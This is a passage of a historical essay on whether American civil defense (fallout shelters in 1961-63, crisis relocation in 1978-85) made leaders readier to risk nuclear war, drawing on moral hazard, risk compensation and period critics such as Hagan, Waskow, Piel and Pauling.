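# Whether Planning to Survive a Catastrophe Makes Leaders Readier to Risk It

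## What survival planning is, and what critics feared it would do

Survival planning means preparing to reduce deaths and restore society after a catastrophe, rather than working to prevent one. Its longest-running example is civil defense, the measures governments take to protect civilians in war, such as shelters, warning systems, evacuation, and stockpiles of food and medicine. From the 1950s to the 1980s, American civil defense planners prepared mainly for a Soviet nuclear attack, and critics argued that the plans could make leaders readier to risk nuclear war. A similar dispute has since begun over plans to survive a disaster caused by AI systems.

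In a hypothetical case, a president must either give in to a Soviet demand over Berlin or refuse and accept some chance of nuclear war. His advisers tell him that an all-out attack would kill 40 million Americans if they had no shelters, but that the existing shelters would reduce the toll to 20 million. Critics feared that the lower figure would make a president in this position more willing to refuse.

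Herman Kahn, a strategist who led the panel of expert witnesses at congressional hearings on civil defense in 1961, made a blunt case for shelters: "It is better to have 20 million dead than 40 million dead." The line appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), a report that strongly favored shelters. It is hard to dispute, but it compares two outcomes of the same attack, and the critics were worried about the chance that the attack would happen at all.

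### Blast, fallout and what protection can do

Blast and heat cause most of the deaths near a nuclear explosion. The blast consists of violent wind and a wave of pressure, which is measured in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. The table gives the effects of a one-megaton explosion, equal to a million tons of TNT, 8,000 feet above a city. The figures come from *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress, prepared for the Senate.

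| Distance from the point below the explosion | Pressure | Peak wind | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | 20 psi | 470 mph | Reinforced concrete buildings fall |
| 3.0 miles | 10 psi | 290 mph | Most factories and commercial buildings collapse |
| 4.4 miles | 5 psi | 160 mph | Typical houses collapse |
| 5.9 miles | 3 psi | 95 mph | Houses suffer severe damage; wind can kill people in the open |
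| 11.6 miles | 1 psi | 35 mph | Flying glass and debris endanger people |

Most blast victims die because a building falls on them or the wind throws them against something. The body itself can withstand up to about 30 psi, so a strong enough room saves lives, and the table can be used to estimate how many it might save. Typical houses collapse anywhere within 4.4 miles, a circle of about 61 square miles. A shelter that withstands 10 psi fails only within 3 miles, or 28 square miles, and one that withstands 20 psi fails within about 2 miles, though even the best shelter fails under a direct hit. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an attacker who wants to destroy the shelters can explode the weapon lower, which raises the pressure near the center but reduces the area of general destruction.

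Fallout reaches much farther than blast. A weapon that explodes at or near the ground throws soil into the air, and the wind carries this material, now radioactive, until it falls. An explosion high enough to keep its fireball off the ground produces very little immediate fallout. After an American hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini atoll in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission reported contamination over 7,000 square miles, according to *Our Missing Shield*, a history of civil defense written for the federal government (Yoshpe, 1981).

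Ordinary materials can block most of this radiation. Eighteen inches of earth or twelve inches of concrete cut gamma rays, the penetrating kind, to a tenth of their strength, and each further layer of the same thickness cuts the remainder to a tenth again. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, the radiation outdoors adds up to 4,000 rem (a unit of biological damage) over a week. A dose of 450 rem in a short time kills about half the people who receive it. An average basement lets in a tenth of the radiation, so a family there would receive almost 400 rem and might well die. With 18 inches of earth piled against the windows and exposed walls, the family would receive 40 rem, too little to cause any illness they would notice at the time. With 36 inches, they would receive only 4 rem.

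A fallout shelter shields people from radioactive dust but not from nearby blast or fire, so it would do little for someone two miles from the explosion. It can be cheap, but the family has to stay inside for a few days to over a month and needs food, water, sanitation and clean air. A subway station without special supplies is therefore a poor fallout shelter, even though it protects people well from blast.

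Evacuation instead protects people by moving them away from the blast, but nobody can reliably predict where the fallout will land, so evacuees also need shelter at their destination. The Office of Technology Assessment called evacuation a poor strategy for people whose only danger is fallout. Evacuation also takes days, so there would be no time to empty a city after radar detected incoming missiles. A government would have to order the evacuation during the crisis, before any attack.

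Blanchard (1985), a federal civil defense planner, wrote in *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* that every government study published in the decades he covered showed civil defense saving tens of millions of lives. Bardyl Tirana, who ran the federal program in the late 1970s, gave a much smaller figure. Yoshpe quotes him as saying that a large attack would kill about 140 million Americans, some 80 million would survive by accident, and thirty years of civil defense might add six to eight million survivors. The two claims are compatible because Blanchard was describing what a serious program could do, while Tirana was describing what the country actually had.

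Both also depend on what the enemy targets. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized a 1978 study by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which estimated that evacuation might limit Soviet deaths in a nuclear war to between 25 and 35 million, but that some 50 million might die if the United States targeted the evacuees. The figure that the advisers give the president in the invented case therefore depends as much on a guess about Soviet targeting as on facts about shelters.

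### Deterrence and counterforce

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that the other side is unwilling to accept. American deterrence relied on the threat that, if the Soviet Union attacked, the surviving American weapons would destroy it in retaliation. Such a threat works only while the people and industry it is aimed at remain exposed, so civil defense fits awkwardly into the theory. Although a shelter injures nobody, if one side could protect most of its population, the other side's threat would deter it somewhat less.

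In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their anti-missile defenses, and several of the negotiators later said that the agreement assumed each side would leave the other able to inflict unacceptable damage. Blanchard summed up the assumption as "safety lay in vulnerability," and he saw that it applied to shelters too: highly effective civil defense could upset the balance just as anti-missile weapons could. (Nobody in the American program was proposing anything that effective.)

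Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, in part to limit the damage they can do. The usual targets are missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases. Many cities would escape the blast of such an attack, but silos are small and heavily reinforced, so planners assign them ground-level explosions, which produce fallout. Fallout shelters could therefore help most in this kind of war. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed earlier calculations and concluded that a major counterforce attack might kill as many as 20 million people.

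Counterforce and civil defense also complement each other for a side that strikes first, because it can destroy some of the weapons aimed at it and shelter its people from the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the effect of civil defense on "crisis stability" (roughly, how far a crisis itself pushes either side toward attacking) among the key questions it had not tried to answer.

### American civil defense from 1950 to 1985

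President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, during the Korean War and sixteen months after the first Soviet atomic test. The agency asked Congress for $403 million, most of it for shelters, and received $31.8 million. Later budgets followed the same pattern. The table groups annual appropriations by agency, unadjusted for inflation, using Yoshpe's figures up to fiscal 1980 and Blanchard's for 1984.

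| Agency | Years | Annual appropriation, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Civil Defense Administration | 1950–58 | $32 to $94 |
| Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization | 1958–61 | $53 to $87 |
| Office of Civil Defense, in the Pentagon | 1961–72 | $61 to $208 |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, also in the Pentagon | 1972–79 | $82 to $105 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | from 1979 | $100 in 1980, $169 in 1984 |

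Inflation makes the record worse than it looks. In constant dollars the program received less in 1980 than in its first year.

Planners had trouble with money, and the weapons also kept changing faster than the plans. In the early 1950s, officials planned to evacuate cities in the hours between the first radar warning and the arrival of Soviet bombers. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, people would have had to travel farther to be safe. The Bikini test the following year showed that fallout could cover the countryside they would flee to. From 1957, the prospect of long-range missiles meant that officials could no longer count on hours of warning.

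In 1957 the Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower, recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters over several years and argued that they would save nearly half of those who would otherwise become casualties. Eisenhower declined. Civil defense received its record appropriation under President Kennedy, for the fallout shelter program of 1961. Spending then fell, and in the 1970s the civil defense agencies turned much of their attention to floods and tornadoes. From 1975 they also drew up plans for crisis relocation, moving people out of likely target areas during a crisis and before any attack. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a larger program, at about $4.2 billion over seven years, but Congress granted only a modest increase.

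The United States never built the protection that supporters wanted and critics feared. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1979 that "no one at all" thought the country had an effective civil defense, and according to Blanchard, the CIA put the cost of matching the Soviet program at roughly $3 billion a year. No American president has faced a crisis with shelters that could be relied on to halve the number of deaths, so the historical record offers no clean test of how a president with such shelters would behave.

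### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Two ideas from outside military strategy help to state the critics' worry exactly. People often run them together.

A tourist who has bought full insurance on a rental car leaves it in a narrow street where he would never park his own. If a truck scrapes the door, the insurer pays. This is moral hazard: taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A hiker who has strapped spikes to her boots crosses an icy slope that she would otherwise have walked around. If she falls, the broken leg is hers. This is risk compensation: taking more risk because a protection makes the risk seem less costly, whoever bears the loss. (The examples only fix the meanings. How often tourists and hikers behave like this is something one would have to go and measure.)

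The difference affects how the behavior can be changed. If the tourist had to pay the first thousand dollars of any damage, he would probably find a parking garage. No similar measure would work on the hiker, because she already bears the whole loss. She may also be making a sensible trade by accepting a small remaining danger for a shorter walk, whereas the tourist gains his convenience partly at someone else's expense.

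A president with a deep bunker and an unprotected public is in the tourist's position. A president who would feel every American death as his own loss could still behave like the hiker, and accept a greater chance of war because shelters had reduced the number who would die in it. The critics' argument therefore does not require callous leaders. Even a conscientious president with a well-sheltered public would face some moral hazard, because the war would also kill people in other countries, whom American shelters do not protect.

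### Five ways a plan might affect a decision to risk war

Supporters of civil defense knew the objection well. The House Committee on Government Operations called it the "too effective" argument, and described the fear that civil defense might "instill confidence, whether false or true," that a country can manage a nuclear war. The committee opposed the argument, but its summary is useful because it distinguishes true confidence from false confidence, which are different problems. The committee also mentioned fears that shelters would persuade the public that it could survive, or make the Soviet government suspicious enough to strike first. The protection of leaders belongs on this list too, since President Carter's 1978 civil defense directive included the survival of the country's leadership among its aims. One plan can have several of these effects at once.

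1. The plan lowers the real loss. Fewer people would die in a war, so a leader who weighs costs against gains accepts a higher chance of one. This is risk compensation based on a correct estimate.
2. The plan makes the loss seem lower than it is. The leader believes that the shelters or the evacuation would work better than they would, and runs a risk that he would refuse if he knew the truth.
3. The plan protects the leaders themselves. Those who decide expect to survive with their families and their government, while other people bear most of the loss. This is moral hazard.
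4. The plan wins public consent. Citizens who expect to survive put up less resistance to a dangerous policy, and a leader who was already willing to run the risk finds himself freer to do so.
5. The plan changes what the adversary expects. The other side takes the preparations as a sign that the country is ready to fight, and it may become more cautious, or build more weapons, or decide to attack before the protection is in place.

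## The shelter controversy of 1961 to 1963

In the autumn of 1961, the federal government was urging American families to build fallout shelters, and many people began to debate whether the shelters could make war more likely. Some of the critics' arguments hold only if shelters fail to protect people, while others hold only if they succeed.

### Kennedy's program and what Congress paid for

The Gaither Committee proposed a $25 billion shelter program to strengthen deterrence as well as save lives. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, a history of how citizens responded to nuclear policy, quotes the committee's claim that a shelter program would "forcibly augment our deterrent power." Eisenhower declined the proposal, and his officials chose a cheaper course, encouraging families from 1958 to build their own shelters. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the country had only about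 1,500 home shelters, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980).

Kennedy changed the mood with a televised speech on July 25, 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that might end American access to West Berlin. Kennedy told some 50 million listeners that the United States would meet force with force, asked for money for fallout protection, and promised to let every citizen know how to protect his family. American Heritage gives the request as $93 million. Yoshpe's budget figures show a record total of about $208 million for civil defense, so the $93 million probably covered only part of the program.

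Civil defense offices then handed out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters. The number of shelter manufacturers rose from 40 in July to 120 with government approval in September, and hundreds more sold shelters without it. Willard Libby, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, wrote in a syndicated newspaper series that 90 to 95 percent of Americans could survive an attack if they had shelters, and that he had built his own for $30. (A brush fire later destroyed part of it.)

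For fiscal 1963 Kennedy asked for much more. Cummings, in *Civil Defense*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, reports that he requested $695 million and Congress granted $113 million, about a sixth. The largest item in the request was a $460 million subsidy to help schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions build shelters, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*, a digest of period news. On August 2, 1962, in his *Letter to the Chairmen of the Senate and House Appropriations Committees*, Kennedy was still telling Congress that the federal government had an "inescapable responsibility" to limit the loss of life.

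### The professors and the "false sense of security"

About 200 professors in the Boston area signed an open letter urging Kennedy to scrap the fallout shelter plans. The New York Times published it on November 10, 1961, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Open Letter on Nuclear Policy* (1962). Professors at Columbia raised money to reprint it. Almost 200 more in Cleveland wrote their own letter, which called the program "a cruel deception" and argued that effective protection would take the country's entire capital investment. In Iowa, eight physicists pointed out that Libby had based his percentages on a particular kind of attack that was not the most likely one. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (1961) reported that all four groups made the same main argument, that shelters create "a false sense of security," which makes nuclear war more likely.

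The Boston signers also objected to a growing habit of accepting nuclear war as inevitable. This is a separate worry, because people could fall into that habit without overrating the shelters. A family that has dug a shelter, stocked it and drilled the children may come to think of nuclear war as something that happens to people, like a flood, and stop pressing the government to prevent it.

One signer, the Harvard assistant dean Edward Pattullo, complained that planners began every discussion by giving up on the people near the explosion, which meant Cambridge, New York and Los Angeles. "It's we who are being written off," he told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, in *Present CD Planning Ignores University, Pattullo Maintains* (1961).

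Academics were divided over the shelter program, though. At Princeton, 100 faculty members signed a letter against it and 120 signed one in favor, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Shelters Cause Split In Princeton Faculty*.

The professors' main argument also doesn't explain how misleading the public would affect a president's decision to go to war. A homeowner might well believe a cheerful booklet, but a president has his own experts and their casualty estimates. If only the public is deceived, its false confidence has to influence him through politics, and another critic tried to explain how.

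### Who has to believe in the shelters

Hagan (1961), a teaching fellow at Harvard writing in The Nation, started from the official claim that shelters would help deter the Soviet Union. He asked which American threat the shelters would strengthen.

He argued that shelters would add little or nothing to the threat to retaliate after a Soviet attack, because the surviving missiles could be launched even if most citizens were dead, and Soviet leaders knew it. Shelters also would not remove a Soviet motive by leaving fewer people to kill, since the Soviet Union threatened to kill Americans only to get its way. If shelters weakened that threat, the Soviet Union would build better weapons.

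Hagan concluded that the strategic use of shelters was to make convincing a threat to strike first in response to something less than an attack on the United States. For example, the United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons if East German officials took control of the roads to West Berlin. That threat would be hard to believe if the Soviet reply would kill most Americans, but easier to believe if Americans seemed to be protected.

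Hagan's point about retaliation is open to challenge in one narrow case. If the Soviet Union attacked only missile bases and spared the cities, a president might hesitate to retaliate because the next Soviet attack would hit the cities. Shelters could then make retaliation more believable too. This exception does not weaken his point about first strikes.

Hagan argued that the shelters would not have to work, because Soviet leaders would judge American resolve partly by how safe Americans appeared to feel. The country would not pay for real protection, he argued, so officials had found a cheap substitute: "to convince the people that they are sheltered even when they are not." He doubted that Kennedy, who knew the likely death toll, would start a nuclear war over who stamped papers at a checkpoint. On this account, the president was bluffing, and the American public had to believe the bluff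 for Moscow to believe it.

Wrong (1962), a sociologist writing in Partisan Review, doubted that many people, even top policymakers, could keep coolly treating civil defense as a show for the Russians. He wrote that the United States wanted its responses to look unpredictable but seemed able to achieve this only by creating a situation in which "they really become unpredictable." Another contributor to the same issue thought the shelter boom was already reassuring some leaders that the country could "afford nuclear brinkmanship because we have taken out insurance."

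Some supporters of shelters described the same effect and approved of it. Robey quotes a 1961 article in National Review, a conservative magazine, which predicted that if war came the president would "find it easier to touch the red button" once shelters had greatly reduced the consequences. This would be risk compensation in response to a real reduction in harm, rather than a false sense of security.

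The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm accepted that shelters would strengthen deterrence. "What we gain in political deterrence we pay for in increased probability of war," he wrote, in a line that Robey also quotes. Fromm and Maccoby (1962) discussed the subject at length in the magazine Commentary. Fromm and National Review agreed that shelters would make American threats stronger and American leaders readier to carry them out, but disagreed about whether the stronger deterrent was worth the greater risk of war. Neither had evidence of how a president would behave once the country had shelters.

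### Fire, and a better use for the money

Gerard Piel, the publisher of Scientific American, attacked the assumption behind fallout shelters. Government planners expected the Soviet Union to aim at bomber bases and missile sites, leaving most people with only fallout to fear. Piel replied that an attacker could explode its weapons high above cities instead, causing enormous fires and little fallout. He estimated that a 50-megaton bomb would cause blast destruction out to 13 miles and start fires out to 50 miles, an area about fifteen times as large. People in backyard shelters could burn or suffocate.

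Piel also described a "delicate paradox" in which civil defense, meant to reduce the deaths in an attack, may make an attack more likely. In *The Illusion of Civil Defence*, a review of Piel's article, Schwartz (1961) thought that this was a familiar emotional appeal, and complained that Piel never asked how well fallout shelters would work if the planners were right about the targets. The complaint is fair. Piel showed that fallout shelters could fail against one kind of attack, which is a good reason to distrust a figure like Libby's 95 percent, but he did not show that they were useless. Time also reported that scientists thought a firestorm was possible but that no one could be sure.

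Linus Pauling, another chemist with a Nobel Prize, compared spending on shelters with spending on preventing war in *Prepare for survival; Is civil defense futile?*, a National Association of Educational Broadcasters radio program from about 1960. He said that spending $100 billion on shelters might save 20 million Americans in a great nuclear war, perhaps even 40 million. But if the same money could cut the chance of war by 10 or 20 percent, he said, it would in a sense save just as many.

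The arithmetic is correct if an unrestrained war would kill nearly everyone, as Pauling believed. A tenth of 180 million people is 18 million, and a fifth is 36 million. Pauling thought war was close to certain, but the comparison also holds if war is less likely, because the expected number of lives saved by shelters and by a 10 percent cut in the risk would shrink by the same proportion.

The practical weakness in Pauling's argument is that he did not explain how spending $100 billion would cut the risk of war by 10 percent, whereas a government can simply buy concrete for shelters. Negotiation also costs little, so a country could pay for shelters and still negotiate. If shelters draw effort away from disarmament, it is probably by taking up political attention rather than money. Pauling's comparison would hold even if shelters had no effect on how leaders behave.

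### Waskow's test: red or dead

In November 1961, Kennedy offered the slogan "Neither Red nor dead" as a guide to American policy. "Red" commonly meant surrender to communism, and "dead" meant nuclear war. Waskow (1961) used the slogan as a test for shelters in *Civil defense*, a pamphlet distributed by a Quaker organization.

He defined "dead" as every American dying within a year of the start of a nuclear war, and "red" as an all-powerful central government having wiped out free enterprise, free speech and free elections in the United States. He thought a program should be supported if it made both outcomes less likely, seriously re-examined if it made one less likely but the other more likely, and rejected if it made both more likely.

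To decide whether shelters made war more likely, Waskow compared two schools of thought in the Pentagon. Counterforce strategists, mostly in the Air Force, wanted civil defense to keep the public out of the way. Their critics, many of them in the Army and Navy, preferred deterrence based on each side having weapons that could survive an attack. Waskow pointed out that this policy logically required both countries to have no civil defense.

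He thought that counterforce and civil defense together led to brinkmanship. Supporters said that civil defense would "stiffen the national will," which he took to mean that the public and the government would be more willing to go to the edge of war than to negotiate. Shelters could have this effect even if they saved nobody, because widespread belief in them might push a future administration into a more belligerent stance.

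Waskow also considered how Soviet leaders could interpret American preparations. Some counterforce strategists wanted the option of answering an invasion of Western Europe with an ultimatum and, if that failed, a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. The government would have to evacuate the cities before issuing the ultimatum. Soviet leaders would see the evacuation, conclude that an American strike might be coming, and have a strong reason to attack at once, while the evacuees were in the open. This argument is strongest against evacuation just before a strike. It applies much less to a basement stocked two years earlier, because Soviet leaders could not infer from it that an attack was imminent.

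Permanent shelters could provoke a slower response. Waskow expected the Soviet Union to answer them with bigger weapons, because increasing a bomb's yield from 20 megatons to 100 was easier than improving the protection of a whole population. The Soviet defense minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, however, dismissed shelters as "coffins and tombs prepared in advance" in an interview that Time reported. His remark might mean that Soviet leaders did not see shelters as much of a threat, but a boastful interview is poor evidence of their private views.

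Waskow argued that fire, disease, hunger and the collapse of government would kill everyone who came out of the shelters, so that no American would be alive on the first anniversary of the war. He gave good reasons to expect terrible losses, but none to expect that everyone would die. Tirana later estimated that there would be about 80 million survivors, but did not settle how many of them would still be alive a year after the attack.

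Waskow argued that a serious civil defense program would threaten liberty. The federal government would have to regulate building, decide where industry could locate and order repeated drills, and he feared it would begin to treat critics of civil defense as disloyal. New York had already arrested and jailed people who refused to take part in drills. He concluded that civil defense made Americans more likely to die and more likely to lose their freedom first. He wanted Kennedy to publicly abandon both civil defense and weapons suited to a first strike, and Congress to move $300 million from civil defense to disarmament research.

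This test of war against surrender has an obvious gap. Waskow defined "Red" in a way that leaves out the defenders' main fear, which was that an unprotected America would have to give in to Soviet threats. Elsewhere in the pamphlet, he partly answered this fear by describing stronger conventional forces as the way to defend American interests abroad. But even if every step of his test is correct, it does not show whether shelters made surrender to the Soviet Union more or less likely.

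### Did civil defense keep the public behind deterrence?

Because the program offered so little protection, historians later asked what it was for. In *The Imaginary War* (1994), a study of civil defense in the early Cold War, Guy Oakes argued that its main purpose was to manage public fear. Deterrence exposed Americans to nuclear attack, and Oakes thought they would tolerate it only if they believed they could survive its failure. Officials therefore taught them that survival was a matter of training and self-discipline. According to Robey's summary, Andrew Grossman made the related argument in 2001 that policymakers needed the public to accept deterrence in order to establish their own legitimacy.

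If the 1961 campaign had this purpose, very few people responded as officials hoped. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials distributed 260,000 copies of the shelter booklet, but by November 19 only 19 people had applied for a shelter permit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) cites an estimate of 200,000 shelters nationwide by 1965, or one for every 266 households. The number is uncertain because many owners built in secret.

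Oakes's argument could still be partly right despite these numbers. People may find comfort in a plan without spending $2,000 on it, and a government that wanted only their consent would not need them to build shelters. His evidence also came mainly from the years before Kennedy took office.

But there are signs that the shelter program never gave people that comfort. "We're all going to be dead in the first five minutes anyway," an Omaha resident told a reporter. Robey found angry letters to Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York and the leading champion of home shelters, from people who thought the whole program was a fraud. She concludes that civil defense reminded Americans that war was possible and that their lives depended on a larger strategy. People who write to a governor are not a representative sample. In a 1959 survey around Washington, D.C., about a fifth of respondents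 thought any preparation would be useless, and others had merely put off preparing.

The United States went on threatening nuclear retaliation whether or not the suburbs had shelters. Oakes may well be right about what officials intended, but public support for deterrence does not seem to have depended on their success. Some feared that shelters would win over the public and so free a president to run risks, but a public that does not feel protected gives him no such freedom.

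### Why the program shrank

The moral dispute over shelters began in August 1961, when a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep his neighbors out. In late September a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, wrote that Christian ethics allowed a family to defend its shelter by force. Clergy of many denominations were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called the idea of turning neighbors away at gunpoint "utterly immoral," and Billy Graham and the Methodist bishops also publicly opposed home shelters. Buyers began to ask contractors to keep their projects secret, and one Milwaukee company advertised unmarked trucks.

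American Heritage treats this outcry as the turning point and suggests that the country could have overcome its other difficulties with shelters, but its own account gives reasons to doubt this. Three years of official encouragement had produced only about 1,500 shelters before the argument about rifles began. Residents of Elk Grove Village, Illinois, were eager to build in August, but the crawl spaces under their houses were too low and the ground was too wet to dig. Three months later, nobody there had built a shelter. Prefabricated models cost around $2,000. One civil defense official found that 27 of the 30 home shelters he inspected failed to meet minimum requirements.

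The official estimates also lost credibility. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the campaign for shelters, said shelters could cut casualties from about 50 million to 5 million in the attack one study considered. I. F. Stone, a journalist who had covered the hearings, objected that the study assumed about 1,500 megatons when the Soviet Union could send 20,000. Both men appeared on the radio program with Pauling, and listeners could not easily judge who was right.

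The fate of the public program is the best evidence against the moral explanation. The quarrel about guns concerned private shelters that the owner could lock. By early 1962 the government had shifted its emphasis to community shelters, and most of the $695 million request was for them. Congress still cut the request by five-sixths. Albert Thomas, an established opponent of civil defense spending, chaired one of the two subcommittees examining it. The full cost would also have been much larger than the request. Waskow reports that Holifield's own subcommittee had estimated $20 billion for one fallout shelter space per American.

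Cummings attributes the cut to the easing of the Berlin crisis, the loss of public interest and Congress's existing doubts. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives lack of public interest as the main cause of the decline, ahead of arms control agreements and the government's reluctance to pay. The moral objection probably hurt home shelters by making people ashamed of them, but cost, disbelief and indifference did more to shrink the program as a whole. The fear that shelters would make leaders readier to risk war hardly figures in these explanations, so we can learn little from the program's collapse about whether Americans found that argument convincing.

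According to his aide Arthur Schlesinger, Kennedy came to wish that he had never said the things that set off the excitement. He still wanted the shelter money, and told reporters in July 1962 that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested." The Cuban missile crisis that October brought a small flurry of inquiries but few sales. In Cambridge, where the professors' letter had drawn many of its signatures, the transit authority had posted shelter signs for 8,106 people in three subway stations, but nobody had stocked the stations. Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, did not press Congress for the subsidy Kennedy had wanted.

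## The evacuation controversy of 1978 to 1985

In the early 1980s, many shelter signs still hung on Harvard buildings in Cambridge, although the shelter program had ended and the rooms held no supplies. According to Garcia in *The Civil Defense Solution*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, the government had sent the biscuits to famine victims in Bangladesh in 1975 and thrown everything else away.

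From 1978, federal planners relied on crisis relocation instead. An evacuation plan costs little in peacetime, but a president would have to carry it out at the most dangerous point of a confrontation, while the other side watched for signs of an attack. This gave critics a new reason to fear survival planning. Another was that some officials talked as if the United States could survive a nuclear war and even win it.

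### From Cambridge to Greenfield

FEMA's planners assumed that a nuclear war would grow out of a long crisis and that Soviet leaders would empty their own cities before attacking, which would take at least a week. The United States would notice, and the president could order an evacuation in response. The planners counted on having three to seven days after his order. The fullest account of these assumptions is *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a General Accounting Office audit for a Senate subcommittee.

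Russell Clanahan, a FEMA official, explained the guess to Garcia. He said the Soviet Union had blast shelters for only a quarter of its city dwellers, so if it launched a surprise attack, it would lose 100 million people whom it could have moved to safety first. This is a fair argument about a Soviet leader who had chosen war in advance, but it applies much less to one who thought American missiles were about to launch, because he would not have a week to evacuate the cities.

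As the crisis grew, local officials would start to prepare the public. FEMA had already given them a 27-minute film about fallout and shelters, along with 15 ready-to-print newspaper articles. Zuckerman (1982) reported in *The Last Picture Show* that planners wanted local stations to show the film on their own initiative, because a federal request for a national broadcast might make it look as if the United States was preparing for war and so worsen the crisis.

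Once the order to leave came, about 100,000 people in Cambridge would travel 100 miles west to Greenfield, a town of 20,000. Most would drive along Route 2. Those without cars, including most Harvard students, would take the Boston to Greenfield train, which would stop in Cambridge and repeat its two-and-a-half-hour run several times a day. Police would seal off the major routes to prevent a stampede, but leaving would be voluntary. Douglas Forbes, FEMA's chief planner in Massachusetts, expected the move to take about 60 hours.

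Evacuating the city by car is more plausible than evacuating it by train. With three people in each car, the whole city would need about 33,000 cars, or some 550 an hour for 60 hours. A highway can carry that many unless too many people from Boston and its suburbs are also using it. A single train with room for 1,000 passengers could make about twelve round trips in the same time, enough for only about an eighth of the city.

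Larger cities were harder to plan for. In a prototype plan for New York, planners sorted residents by ZIP code, license plate and birth date, so that one driver might leave at once while a neighbor waited twelve hours. The Office of Technology Assessment thought evacuation might be impossible in the crowded corridor from Boston to Washington.

In Greenfield, evacuees would sleep in municipal buildings, motels and businesses. Each person would have about 20 square feet, and few would have beds. FEMA took comfort from a survey in which 95 percent of Greenfield's families said they would share their homes with a family from Cambridge. But a town of 20,000 has only about 7,000 households. Even if all the willing families kept their word, they could take in perhaps 20,000 people, a fifth of those arriving.

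The evacuees would then need protection from fallout. Work crews would pile earth against and on top of suitable buildings, and families without a place in one would build "expedient" shelters from doors or small trees covered with earth. FEMA estimated that three to five people could finish one in 6 to 18 hours. *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a critical study by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by a retired admiral, estimated that shelters for 10,000 people would take 300,000 to 500,000 logs. Bad weather would slow the digging. The instructions also called for each family to bring two weeks of food and water, which would not fit in an ordinary car along with the family.

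Food was the weakest part of the evacuation plans. FEMA divided its work into initial plans for moving and receiving evacuees and enhanced plans for shipping them food and medicine afterward. GAO found that nobody had completed an enhanced plan by the end of fiscal 1983. Stocking the shelters was the largest item in FEMA's seven-year budget for protecting the population, at $1.17 billion of $1.86 billion, but Congress gave it no money in the first two years.

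Finally, people would go home if they could. FEMA had drafted two press releases for the host towns. One announced that diplomacy had reduced the danger and that it should be safe to return. The other announced that the United States was at war, in which case people would stay in the shelters until radiation levels dropped. An evacuation would be expensive even if it ended peacefully. The Office of Technology Assessment cited early results of a government study in which the economic effects lasted one to three years. A president therefore could not empty the cities as a precaution every time a crisis looked bad, or keep them empty for long during negotiations.

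### Reagan's program and the 80 percent figure

President Reagan kept this plan and proposed to speed it up. The White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), a directive he signed on February 25, set the goal that about 80 percent of Americans would survive an attack. FEMA was to have the plans and supporting systems ready by the end of 1989. The agency priced its program at $4.2 billion over seven years. It estimated that with existing civil defense only about 40 percent of the country's some 225 million people would survive, about 90 million fewer than under the goal.

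The lower figure is consistent with what Tirana had said in the 1970s about survival by accident. The higher one depended on several conditions, including two stated in Reagan's directive: that the country would have enough warning to disperse the population and that the Soviet Union would aim mainly at military and industrial targets. The second matters a great deal because, as the earlier estimates for Soviet evacuees showed, attacks on the host areas could undo much of the benefit.

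FEMA was also counting only initial survival. The Center for Defense Information, which opposed the program, said the figure also depended on the Soviet Union attacking all at once and missing all 70 nuclear power plants, and on disease, hunger and mass fires killing few people. GAO, which did not oppose the program, also warned that continued survival might depend on food, water, medical supplies and protection from fallout. James Holton, FEMA's director of public affairs, qualified the figure when he gave it to The Harvard Crimson, saying it applied "if everything is in place and we have enough time to do it."

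By the end of fiscal 1983, planners had finished fewer than half of the initial evacuation plans (1,489 of 3,135), and only five of the 30 most heavily populated target areas had one. About 84 million people lived in those 30 areas. FEMA had told the states to begin with the places around missile fields and bomber bases, which an enemy was almost certain to hit first, and the states preferred to begin with small, easy plans. As a result, planning was least advanced where evacuation could have saved the most people.

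Congress granted $147.9 million of the $252.3 million that FEMA requested for 1983. The $4.2 billion did not include blast shelters for four million essential workers, who would commute from the host towns into the target areas to keep factories running. Those shelters might have added $3.6 billion to $6 billion.

### Talk of surviving and winning

In 1961 most officials presented shelters as insurance. By the early 1980s, some officials and candidates were describing civil defense as one of the things needed to win a nuclear war. Critics found their favorite evidence of this in two interviews by Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times.

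The first interview was with George H. W. Bush, then competing with Reagan for the Republican presidential nomination. The newspaper printed it on January 24, 1980, in an article about Bush's attack on President Carter's defense policy. Scheer asked whether being slightly behind in weapons mattered for the United States when each side could destroy the other many times over. Bush answered that the argument would make sense only to someone who believed a nuclear war had no winner, and added, "I don't believe that."

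Scheer asked Bush how one could win a nuclear exchange. Bush answered that the country's command system, its industry and "a percentage of your citizens" would have to survive, and that it would have to do more damage than it suffered. He added that Soviet planning rested on "the ugly concept of a winner in a nuclear exchange." Scheer asked whether he meant that 2 or 5 percent would survive, and Bush said more would. Truthdig's *Classic Scheer Interviews From ‘Playing President’* reprints the conversation.

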